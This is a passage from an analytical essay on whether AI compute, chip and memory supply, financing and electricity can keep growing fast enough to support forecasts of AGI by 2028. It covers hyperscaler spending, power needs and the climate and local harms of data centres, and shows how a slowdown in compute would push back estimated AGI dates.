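Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so it roughly quadrupled each year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute. The rest ran recommendation systems, image generators and other companies' language models, among other things.

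That leaves the two companies room to grow, but not for long. If they keep quadrupling their compute every year while the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the most recent year measured, their share would reach 55% to 73% by the end of 2028. They would be using every AI chip in the world between autumn 2029 and spring 2030. Well before then, they would have to outbid Google, Meta and everyone else for most of the supply.

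So this source of growth can last for about the two years the forecast covers, but not much longer. After that, the leading developers' compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI calculates that the whole industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year to sustain fourfold annual growth. If chips improve 49% a year, spending would have to rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, which is around 7% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

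This is the best version of the critics' claim that scaling is unsustainable, and it comes from researchers who expect compute to keep growing for now. It implies that scaling will become hard to sustain in about 2029, which is too late to rule out AGI in 2028 but a serious problem for any forecast that slips by a couple of years.

### Chips, memory and data

More spending increases compute only if factories can make enough chips. Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chip production and then data. If the fivefold trend continues from Grok 4, developers will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029, a little earlier than Epoch AI's date.

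Chip production has kept growing quickly since that study. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer TPUs are faster, the total computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. This competition weakens any argument based only on Nvidia's GPUs.

The largest single data centres are also growing, though perhaps more slowly than before. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current leader, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be 2.5 times the present record in 13 months, while the trend would give 3.6 times. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because another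 site could overtake Hyperion and companies can spread a training run over several sites.

Memory is a tighter constraint. High-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Three companies supply most of the world's memory chips, and New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices. If the price of memory rose by half and chip makers raised prices in proportion to their costs, AI chips would cost about 32% more, and a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar would shrink to 13%. Dettmers would then be nearly right about price-performance that year, but because of a memory shortage rather than physical limits.

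Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned, because some of the computing capacity it rents from other companies arrived late. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* also reports that Microsoft expects to pay more for memory and storage in 2027. The hourly price of renting a GPU had already risen about 30% by May.

AI companies must divide these chips between research and serving customers. In May, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that earns money on every token has a good reason to use new chips to serve customers, so its training runs could grow more slowly than its total compute.

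Text is scarce too. Longterm Wiki repeats an Epoch AI estimate that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers will use it all up between 2026 and 2032. Under Hoffmann's law, a model should train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²), or about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On the fivefold trend, the largest runs exceed that amount in early 2028.

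A developer who relied only on pre-training with public text would therefore run short of text before the two years are up. But companies also train on images, video, private data and text written by other models, and they use more and more compute for reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers rather than more text. The shortage will probably change how they use compute before it stops them using more. It is unclear whether these substitutes teach a model as much per FLOP. If they don't, scaling laws fitted to ordinary text will predict too much improvement.

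### Who pays

Most of the money comes from a few large cloud companies, which buy the chips and rent many of them to AI developers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. The 84% increase is faster than the 1.7-fold annual growth that the formula requires, though some of the spending is not on AI.

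They can no longer pay for all of this out of what they earn. In June, Epoch AI compared the cash that five companies (these four and Oracle) made from their operations with what they spent on property and equipment. The cash was growing 23% a year and the spending 70%, so spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found that in their latest quarter the five spent $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft made enough cash from its operations to cover its spending.

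The five companies can still report profits because they pay for a data centre at once but spread the cost over several years in their accounts. When Epoch AI made its comparison, all five were profitable and becoming more so. But further growth now depends on savings, lenders and shareholders. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, and that the four largest companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their quarterly results.

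The developers' own spending on compute is smaller but growing faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

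The same filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing very quickly. Its revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third. Four more quarters at that growth rate would multiply revenue by 4.7, but growth has already slowed from 144% the quarter before. The commitments have made the bankruptcy risk that Amodei described to Patel much larger.

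Lenders have been willing to take some of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection.

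Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The unprotected $4.5 billion supports that conclusion, since some investors were willing to rely on Anthropic and the value of the machines. But the guarantors, Broadcom and Google, also profit from selling chips to the industry. If demand for AI fell, they would have to pay out on their guarantees as their chip sales dropped. The partners in the TPU deal hope to finance more than 20 GW of such systems by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion to build a 1 GW data centre, 20 GW would cost about $760 billion, 15 times what lenders have put up for Anthropic so far.

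Investors have also become more nervous since August. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase it. But the companies plan to increase it. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, about 50% more than this year.

Analysts' forecasts fall between the two. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028, then almost no growth until 2030. Spending would grow 1.5 times from 2026 to 2028, well short of the 2.8 times needed to keep the computing power of new chips growing at its recent rate. Such forecasts have been too low before, and the four companies' own plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in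 January to at least $720 billion by October. Even so, spending would have to beat the current consensus by a wide margin for the trend in chip sales to continue to 2028.

### The range for December 2028

A slowdown in spending takes time to show up in the total amount of compute, because companies keep the chips they already have. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, the chips added that year make up about 62% of it at the end. The stock two years later is then

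S₂ = S₀ × (1 + 0.62 × (f₁ + f₂))

where *S₀* is the stock in December 2026, and *f₁* and *f₂* are the amounts of compute added in 2027 and 2028 as multiples of the amount added in 2026. On the recent trend, *f₁* is 2.5 and *f₂* is 6.25. The table assumes that companies retire no chips and that spending on AI chips grows in line with total capital spending. Its last two columns multiply the stock by two years of algorithmic gains, at 3-fold a year and at the 1.5-fold rate suggested by the tests on small models.

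| Spending and chips | Stock of AI compute | Effective compute, methods improving 3-fold a year | Effective compute, methods improving 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend in chip sales continues | 6.4 times | 58 times | 14 times |
| Analysts' spending forecast, chips improve 49% a year | 4.4 times | 40 times | 10 times |
| Analysts' spending forecast, chips stop improving | 2.8 times | 25 times | 6 times |
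| Spending stays at the 2026 level, chips stop improving | 2.2 times | 20 times | 5 times |

Even in the last row, where spending stays flat and chips don't improve, the world's AI compute more than doubles by December 2028. Scaling would stop by then only if companies almost entirely stopped buying chips, and Dettmers's argument doesn't imply that they will.

The table's figures are for the whole world. A developer that doubled its share of the world's chips would have twice as much as the table shows, so the leading companies could still approach the 16-fold growth that a fourfold yearly rate implies. On the analysts' forecast with improving chips, they would need to multiply their share by about 3.6 to reach 16-fold growth. On the earlier assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic would start from 23% to 31% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, so they would need between 83% and all of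 it, which is not plausible. Doubling their share is more realistic and would give them about nine times their present compute.

Whether Dettmers or his critics are right about GPUs determines whether the second or third row applies, and those rows differ by a factor of 1.6. The uncertainty about methods is larger. It is a factor of four in every row, and more if AI has already sped up the research as much as METR's figures suggest.

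## Working out the electricity and other resources needed

When critics call the growth of AI computing unsustainable, they may mean that it can't physically continue, that nobody will go on paying for it, or that it does unacceptable harm. A shortage of electricity or money would delay AGI directly. Harms such as air pollution don't stop a data centre from training models, so they would delay AGI only if people responded by passing laws, refusing permits or protesting until a company gave up on a site.

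### The power for one training run

The average power that a training run draws is

power = total FLOP / (useful FLOP per joule × seconds)

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. "Useful" FLOP are the calculations that go into training the model, so the figure has to allow for the time chips spend waiting and the electricity used for cooling and networking.

A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be about 20 times the size of Grok 4's. If it lasted 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on hardware that gets 3 × 10¹¹ useful FLOP from each joule, it would need about 3.9 GW.

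Real chips fall on either side of that efficiency. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 draws up to 1,700 watts once its share of the cooling and other equipment is included, though the chip is rated at 700. At 400 trillion useful FLOP per second, it performs about 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, estimates that the newer B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100. Both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic. Switching to 8 bits could double the efficiency, but EPRI doubts that developers would get the full doubling in practice.

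| Hardware | Useful FLOP per joule | Power for 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.9 GW |
| B200, 16-bit | 3.8 × 10¹¹ | 3.0 GW |
| B200, 8-bit with the full doubling | 7.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 GW |

Grok 4 provides a check on these numbers. Its training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 0.31 TWh, or 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. That is nearly twice the table's figure for the H100, although xAI trained Grok 4 on H100s. The company may have done much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, or the estimates may be off. Either way, a power calculation like this can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

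The fivefold trend implies a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in December 2028. That run would draw 18 GW for 100 days on B200 chips using 8-bit arithmetic. EPRI's central estimate is that hardware efficiency improves by about a third a year, which would reduce the power needed to about 10 GW after two years. Spreading the run over 200 days would halve that to about 5 GW.

EPRI starts instead from the trend in power, which it calculates by dividing the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and in the length of training runs. With round historical numbers, this gives 4 / (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3-fold growth a year, close to the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW in early 2023, and the cluster that trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 had a peak capacity of about 150 MW.

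Training runs can't keep getting longer at the old rate, because many already last more than 100 days and a developer who waits too long finishes with outdated methods. EPRI therefore expects the power they use to grow somewhat faster than before, by up to 2.9-fold a year. It forecasts runs of 1 to 2 GW by 2028, and Epoch AI puts the range for 2030 at 4 to 16 GW.

If the power needed starts at 150 MW in July 2025 and grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, it reaches 2.2 to 5.7 GW in December 2028. The 10 GW estimate is higher mainly because it uses fivefold annual growth in compute, while EPRI uses 4.2-fold. Over those 41 months, that difference compounds to a factor of 1.8. EPRI didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply this much power.

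### What the largest sites can deliver

The same kind of division gives a forecast for the largest site. The computing performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), or grown about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that by the yearly gain in efficiency gives yearly growth in power of about 1.9-fold. In September 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, with 946 MW of IT power (power for the computers but not the cooling). At that growth rate, the largest site would use about 3.3 GW two years later. The largest site's power has recently grown faster, doubling every ten months since mid-2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and at that pace it would reach 5 GW in the same two years.

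Nothing under construction is that large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) shows that by November Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had passed Colossus 2 with 1,037 MW. These are the largest sites planned:

| Site | Planned IT power | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
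| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Fairwater falls nearly a third short of the 3.3 GW forecast. If it sets the record in the second quarter of 2028 as planned, the record will have doubled in about 16 months instead of ten. A bigger site could still appear, since Epoch AI lists a project only after construction has started. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to 1 GW at 1 to 3.6 years, so a company that started building early in 2027 might just have a 1 GW site ready by the end of 2028. Reaching 3 GW by then would be much harder.

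Fairwater would draw about 2.7 GW, including cooling. With the more efficient hardware assumed for 2028, it could complete about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days if Microsoft devoted the whole site to one run. That is roughly 60 times Grok 4's training compute, but only a quarter of what the fivefold trend requires. A run on the trend line would need almost all the capacity of the five sites in the table, and rival companies own or use those sites. Training compute will therefore probably fall behind the trend by December 2028, unless developers accept much longer runs or connect many sites.

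### The world's electricity

Worldwide, the amounts are less daunting. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected in April that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. In November the agency put the figure at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Both projections imply growth of about 500 TWh in five years. By comparison, the IEA expects total electricity demand worldwide to rise by about 2,100 TWh in the two years to 2027, as Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reported.

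But the IEA forecasts much less data-centre capacity than AI would need if its recent growth continued. Epoch AI counted about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and finds that AI's power requirements roughly double every year. At that rate, AI would need about 240 GW by the end of 2028. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, the IEA puts the capacity of all the world's data centres at 120 GW today and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, for a total of 240 GW. AI alone would therefore need as much capacity by the end of 2028 as the IEA expects all data centres to have by 2030.

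Growth rates show the same gap. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or about 25% more each year. If the hardware's energy efficiency also improves by a third a year, their compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, or 2.8-fold over two years. The analysts' spending forecast, with chips still improving, allows 4.4-fold growth over two years. If the IEA is right, electricity and equipment will limit compute before money does.

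The IEA's forecasts have some credibility, because total data-centre demand grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projection. Estimates of AI's share have been less reliable. The EPRI study of August 2025 assumed that the United States had 5 GW of AI capacity, half the world's total. That implies 10 GW worldwide, a third of what Epoch AI counted a few months later. The IEA has also tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centres by satellite and found that their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW. They are expected to reach about 50 GW when complete. Growth that fast seems likely to exceed a forecast of 25% a year for a while. It is much more doubtful that AI's power can double in both 2027 and 2028.

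### Why the electricity doesn't reach the chips

The electricity shortage is mostly local. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to them. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School says in Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* that firm capacity "at the right place and the right time" is in short supply. A company can fill a building with chips much faster than a utility can build the power line and substation to serve it.

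Generation, storage and large-user projects totalling more than 2,500 GW are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to IEA figures reported by Infobae. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now support. Many of these projects will never be built, which makes the real demand hard to plan for. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) estimates that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% now, depending on how many of the planned projects companies finish.

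Equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA warns that manufacturers of transformers and power electronics will struggle to expand fast enough. By 2027, a single rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households.

Large data centres can also disturb the grid. Their load can change by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, so they need energy storage to protect both their chips and nearby electricity users. 404 Media reported that a data centre disconnected from PJM, the grid that serves 13 states in the eastern US, and lights flickered from Washington to Chicago. The article concluded that building power infrastructure fast enough for AI was "physically and economically impossible", but that is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase in AI sites within two years.

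### Ways round the grid

Companies that can't wait for a grid connection can generate their own power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. But a data centre without a grid connection needs spare turbines in case some break down. The IEA calculates that on-site plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand they serve, so a 2 GW site would need 2.6 to 3.4 GW of turbines at a time when turbines are in high demand. The IEA found that builders had broken ground or cleared land for only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects in the US. It expects 15 to 27 GW of such plants to power data centres by 2030.

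Flexible demand could free more capacity than that. Grids are built for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they have plenty of spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could serve another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. For a site that switched off completely, that would be only about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky notes that companies would already be doing this if it were easy. Stopping thousands of chips in the middle of a training run is technically difficult, and idle chips are expensive. Batteries can cover some of the peaks, but they run down after a few hours.

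Developers can also split one training run between sites. EPRI reports that companies have synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart, and Epoch AI has outlined a hypothetical 10 GW run using a dozen sites spread across thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they try anything so complicated. OpenAI's Stargate programme should exceed 9 GW across its US sites by 2029, so a 10 GW run would need roughly all of that capacity.

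A company short of power could instead serve fewer customers and use the electricity for training. How much this would help depends on how AI companies now divide their power, and estimates differ. Epoch AI thinks training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third, while the United Nations University study discussed below puts inference at 80% to 90%. If the higher estimate for inference is closer to the truth, companies could move more power to training, but they would give up revenue they need to pay for the chips.

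### Whether power will stop growth in the United States

Epoch AI's researchers have become less worried about electricity since 2024, when they ranked it as the tightest limit on scaling. Ostrovsky says US supply can "probably" keep up. US electricity generation has hardly grown for decades, but neither has demand, so the slow growth doesn't show that utilities are unable to build more capacity.

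The main argument is that electricity is cheap compared with the data centre it powers. At the US average of 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 1 GW data centre at full power for a year costs $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion, or about 4% of the $38 billion it costs to build. An owner who has already bought the chips would rather pay double for electricity than leave them idle, and at that price, generating methods too expensive for ordinary customers become worthwhile.

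That is persuasive for 2030 and less so for 2028. Paying more can get one company its turbines sooner, but it can't do that for every company. Epoch AI itself estimated in 2024 that a rapid expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build. Apart from fast projects like xAI's, the power available in December 2028 will come from plants, turbines and connections that companies have already arranged.

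The fivefold trend in training compute therefore looks likely to reach a power limit within the two years, while growth in total compute looks more likely to slow than to stop. The developers' forecast could still be wrong even if electricity were plentiful. None of the academics Live Science interviewed thought plentiful power was a shortcut to AGI, and Samila called energy "necessary but not sufficient".

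### The brain's 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Since people are generally intelligent, general intelligence can't require gigawatts as a matter of physics, and anyone who claims that physics rules out an energy-efficient AGI has to account for the brain's low power use.

The brain's efficiency doesn't show that silicon chips can match it, or that anyone will find out how by 2028. Brains store and process information in the same cells, so they avoid much of the data movement that Dettmers sees as the limit on chips. Developers will have to use descendants of today's chips for the next two years, so the brain's energy use can't be used to estimate how much electricity they will need.

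Critics who draw the opposite conclusion from the 20 watts, that a machine needing a gigawatt to do what a brain does must be on the wrong track, are comparing one brain with a data centre that serves millions of people. A gigawatt would power 50 million brains. A 1 GW data centre would therefore do as much thinking per watt as people do if it could run five million copies of Amodei's "powerful AI" at ten times human speed, but nobody knows whether one could. For small tasks, AI already uses roughly as much energy as a brain. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot reply takes 0.6 watt-hours, which would run a brain for 108 seconds, and many people would need longer than that to write the answer.

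The brain looks far more energy-efficient than AI models at learning. It uses about 5 MWh over 30 years, while training Grok 4 took roughly 59,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because evolution did some of the brain's training in advance and a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Still, it supports the sceptics' complaint that current methods learn very inefficiently. We can't tell from it whether that inefficiency will prevent AGI or only make it expensive.

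### Carbon and water

The climate objection belongs to the third kind, unacceptable harm. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the expectation of imminent AGI baseless and argue that the race to build it could hasten catastrophic and irreversible climate change. They expect fossil fuels to supply most of AI's extra energy, even though the world needs to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before the end of the decade. Some AI leaders hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis, but they see little reason to think anyone can build it in time.

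The figures for AI's energy demand come from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026). It estimates the carbon, water and land footprints of generating electricity for data centres. Aczel and colleagues expect AI to use 40% of that electricity by 2030, up from 20% in 2025, and the last column of the table applies the 40% share.

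| Footprint of data centres' electricity | 2025 | 2030 | AI's part in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 945 TWh | 378 TWh |
| Greenhouse gases (CO₂ equivalent) | 189 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes | 160 million tonnes |
| Water | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres | 3.7 trillion litres |
| Land | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² | 5,800 km² |

Hattiangadi and colleagues write that AI's energy demand will reach 3% of global consumption by 2030. In the report they cite, *all* data centres together will use almost 3% of global *electricity*. AI would use about 1.2% of global electricity. Electricity supplies only about 23% of the energy that people and businesses use, so AI would account for roughly 0.3% of that total, a tenth of the essay's figure. The IEA's projections give AI a larger part of data-centre demand, perhaps half, which would raise these shares a little.

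In both years, the footprints come to about 0.42 kg of CO₂ equivalent and 10 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, which amounts to assuming that electricity gets no cleaner before 2030. The IEA expects renewables to rise from 33% of the world's generation in 2025 to 37% in 2027. Data centres may not benefit much, since TRT Haber reports that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, and coal will supply about half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. Still, the IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% while their electricity use doubles, which implies that their electricity will become somewhat cleaner.

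The same multiples give the footprint of a single run. The 3.9 GW example would use 9.3 TWh over its 100 days, emitting 3.9 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and consuming 93 billion litres of water. Aczel and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 emitted 25,000 tonnes and consumed 600 million litres.

Most of that water goes into generating electricity, often far from the data centre. Cooling uses less but draws on local supplies, so a town in a dry region could reasonably worry more about it. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) reports that a single large data centre can use up to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people. That is about 7 billion litres a year. Generating the electricity for a 1 GW site would take about 88 billion litres a year at the United Nations University's rate.

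Defenders of AI reply that its part in climate change is small. Ostrovsky cites an IEA finding that data centres cause less than 1% of the world's CO₂ emissions, and AI causes only part of that. Closing every data centre would contribute very little to an 18% cut. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from a Washington technology think tank, says data centres are not even the third-largest driver of rising electricity demand. Although nearly every industry could say its share is small, and few are growing this fast, on these figures AI would change the pace of warming only slightly by 2030.

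Nobody can yet say whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall, because its indirect effects could be larger than its own emissions and could go in either direction. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy by 2035, and that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%. Koomey and Masanet say in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that all such effects are deeply uncertain and that many recent assessments lack rigour.

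The climate argument also can't help us estimate when AGI will arrive, because its strength depends on that date. If AGI is decades away, the companies are burning gas for something that will arrive too late to help. But if it is two years away, the emissions before then matter little compared with everything else AGI would change. The argument has its full force only if Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that AGI is remote.

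### When harm causes delay

Local harm can slow construction more than global harm can. After xAI installed gas turbines for its first Memphis data centre, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found that retail prices in the states with the most data centres often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

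People can oppose a data centre before that dispute is settled. Gillin cites a survey in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new ones in their communities, and counts more than 130 protests across dozens of states. A company that loses one permit can apply in another county, but if most counties refuse, it has to build abroad or further from good grid connections. Local opposition is a real threat to the sites that companies want for 2029 and 2030, but a smaller one to Fairwater or New Carlisle, where construction has already started.

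## Turning a compute slowdown into a later date

Someone who accepts the developers' forecast but expects compute to grow more slowly can estimate how much later AGI would arrive. The first step is to assume how much more effective compute AGI needs than today's best models had. The second is to divide by the growth rate, using logarithms because growth multiplies:

years = log(gap) / log(yearly compute growth × yearly algorithmic growth)

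Nobody knows how much more compute AGI would need, and if it needs an ability that more compute can't produce, no amount will be enough. The table uses two hypothetical values, starting from December 2026.

| Growth per year | Hundredfold gap | Ten-thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5-fold, methods 3-fold | 1.7 years (August 2028) | 3.4 years (spring 2030) |
| Compute 2.5-fold, methods 3-fold | 2.3 years (spring 2029) | 4.6 years (summer 2031) |
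| Compute 1.5-fold, methods 2-fold | 4.2 years (early 2031) | 8.4 years (spring 2035) |

The top row continues the trend in frontier training, the middle row uses the trend in chip sales, and the bottom row assumes a slump in both chips and methods. Halving compute growth from 5-fold to 2.5-fold adds seven months to the wait if the gap is a hundredfold and 14 months if it is ten-thousandfold. Raising the gap from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold doubles every wait in the table. The size of the gap is the assumption that matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Researchers have at least roughly measured the growth rates, but the gap could be tenfold or a billionfold.

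At a growth rate of 15-fold a year, effective compute has increased about 26,000-fold since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's models, then on a logarithmic scale it is nearly as far ahead of them as they are ahead of GPT-4. If it needs 100 times as much, it is less than half as far ahead.

The formula can also be used to find the largest gap that would still allow AGI to arrive by a given date. For December 2028, the gap can be at most 225-fold on the top row, 56-fold on the middle row and 9-fold on the bottom row.

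A one-time loss of chips does less damage than slower growth. If a developer gave up half its compute overnight but then kept growing 15-fold a year, it would fall behind by log 2 / log 15 of a year, or about three months. Giving up 90% would set it back ten months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that proposals to restrict American developers would set them back less than one might expect, because each step in ability requires multiplying the compute. The calculation is optimistic, since it assumes that researchers with a tenth of the chips would find better methods just as quickly.

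### How forecasters choose the gap

Forecasters first based their dates on comparisons between computers and the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second a brain performs and forecast when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he revised that to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

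In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to *train* something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median of about 2050. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than she had assumed. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind give central estimates around 2030 when updated with the newer trends. The date moved by about twenty years because she had estimated a large gap between the compute available and the compute needed, and the larger the gap, the more an error in the growth rate shifts the date.

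Newer forecasts use evidence about what AI can already do. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, estimates the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would give up its human programmers to keep. In August 2026 it made the estimate in three ways, by extrapolating time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers.

A simple version of the last of these assumes that if AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guessed that *u* was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a *u* of 20. For *u* − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. Starting from a *u* of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study whose results METR thought were too low,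 moves the date to May 2029.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they had guessed many of the inputs themselves, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### A slowdown that starts in 2028

A real slowdown would probably begin after another year or two of fast growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that would do to METR's time horizons. In their model, a horizon depends on effective training compute, and better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. A shortage of chips therefore slows both kinds of progress. Once methods have adjusted to the new pace, the result is

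future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

with growth measured in logarithms. If compute growth fell from fourfold a year to twofold, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 14.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same training methods. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The fit was good, but the trend levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The researchers did not consider the evidence decisive.

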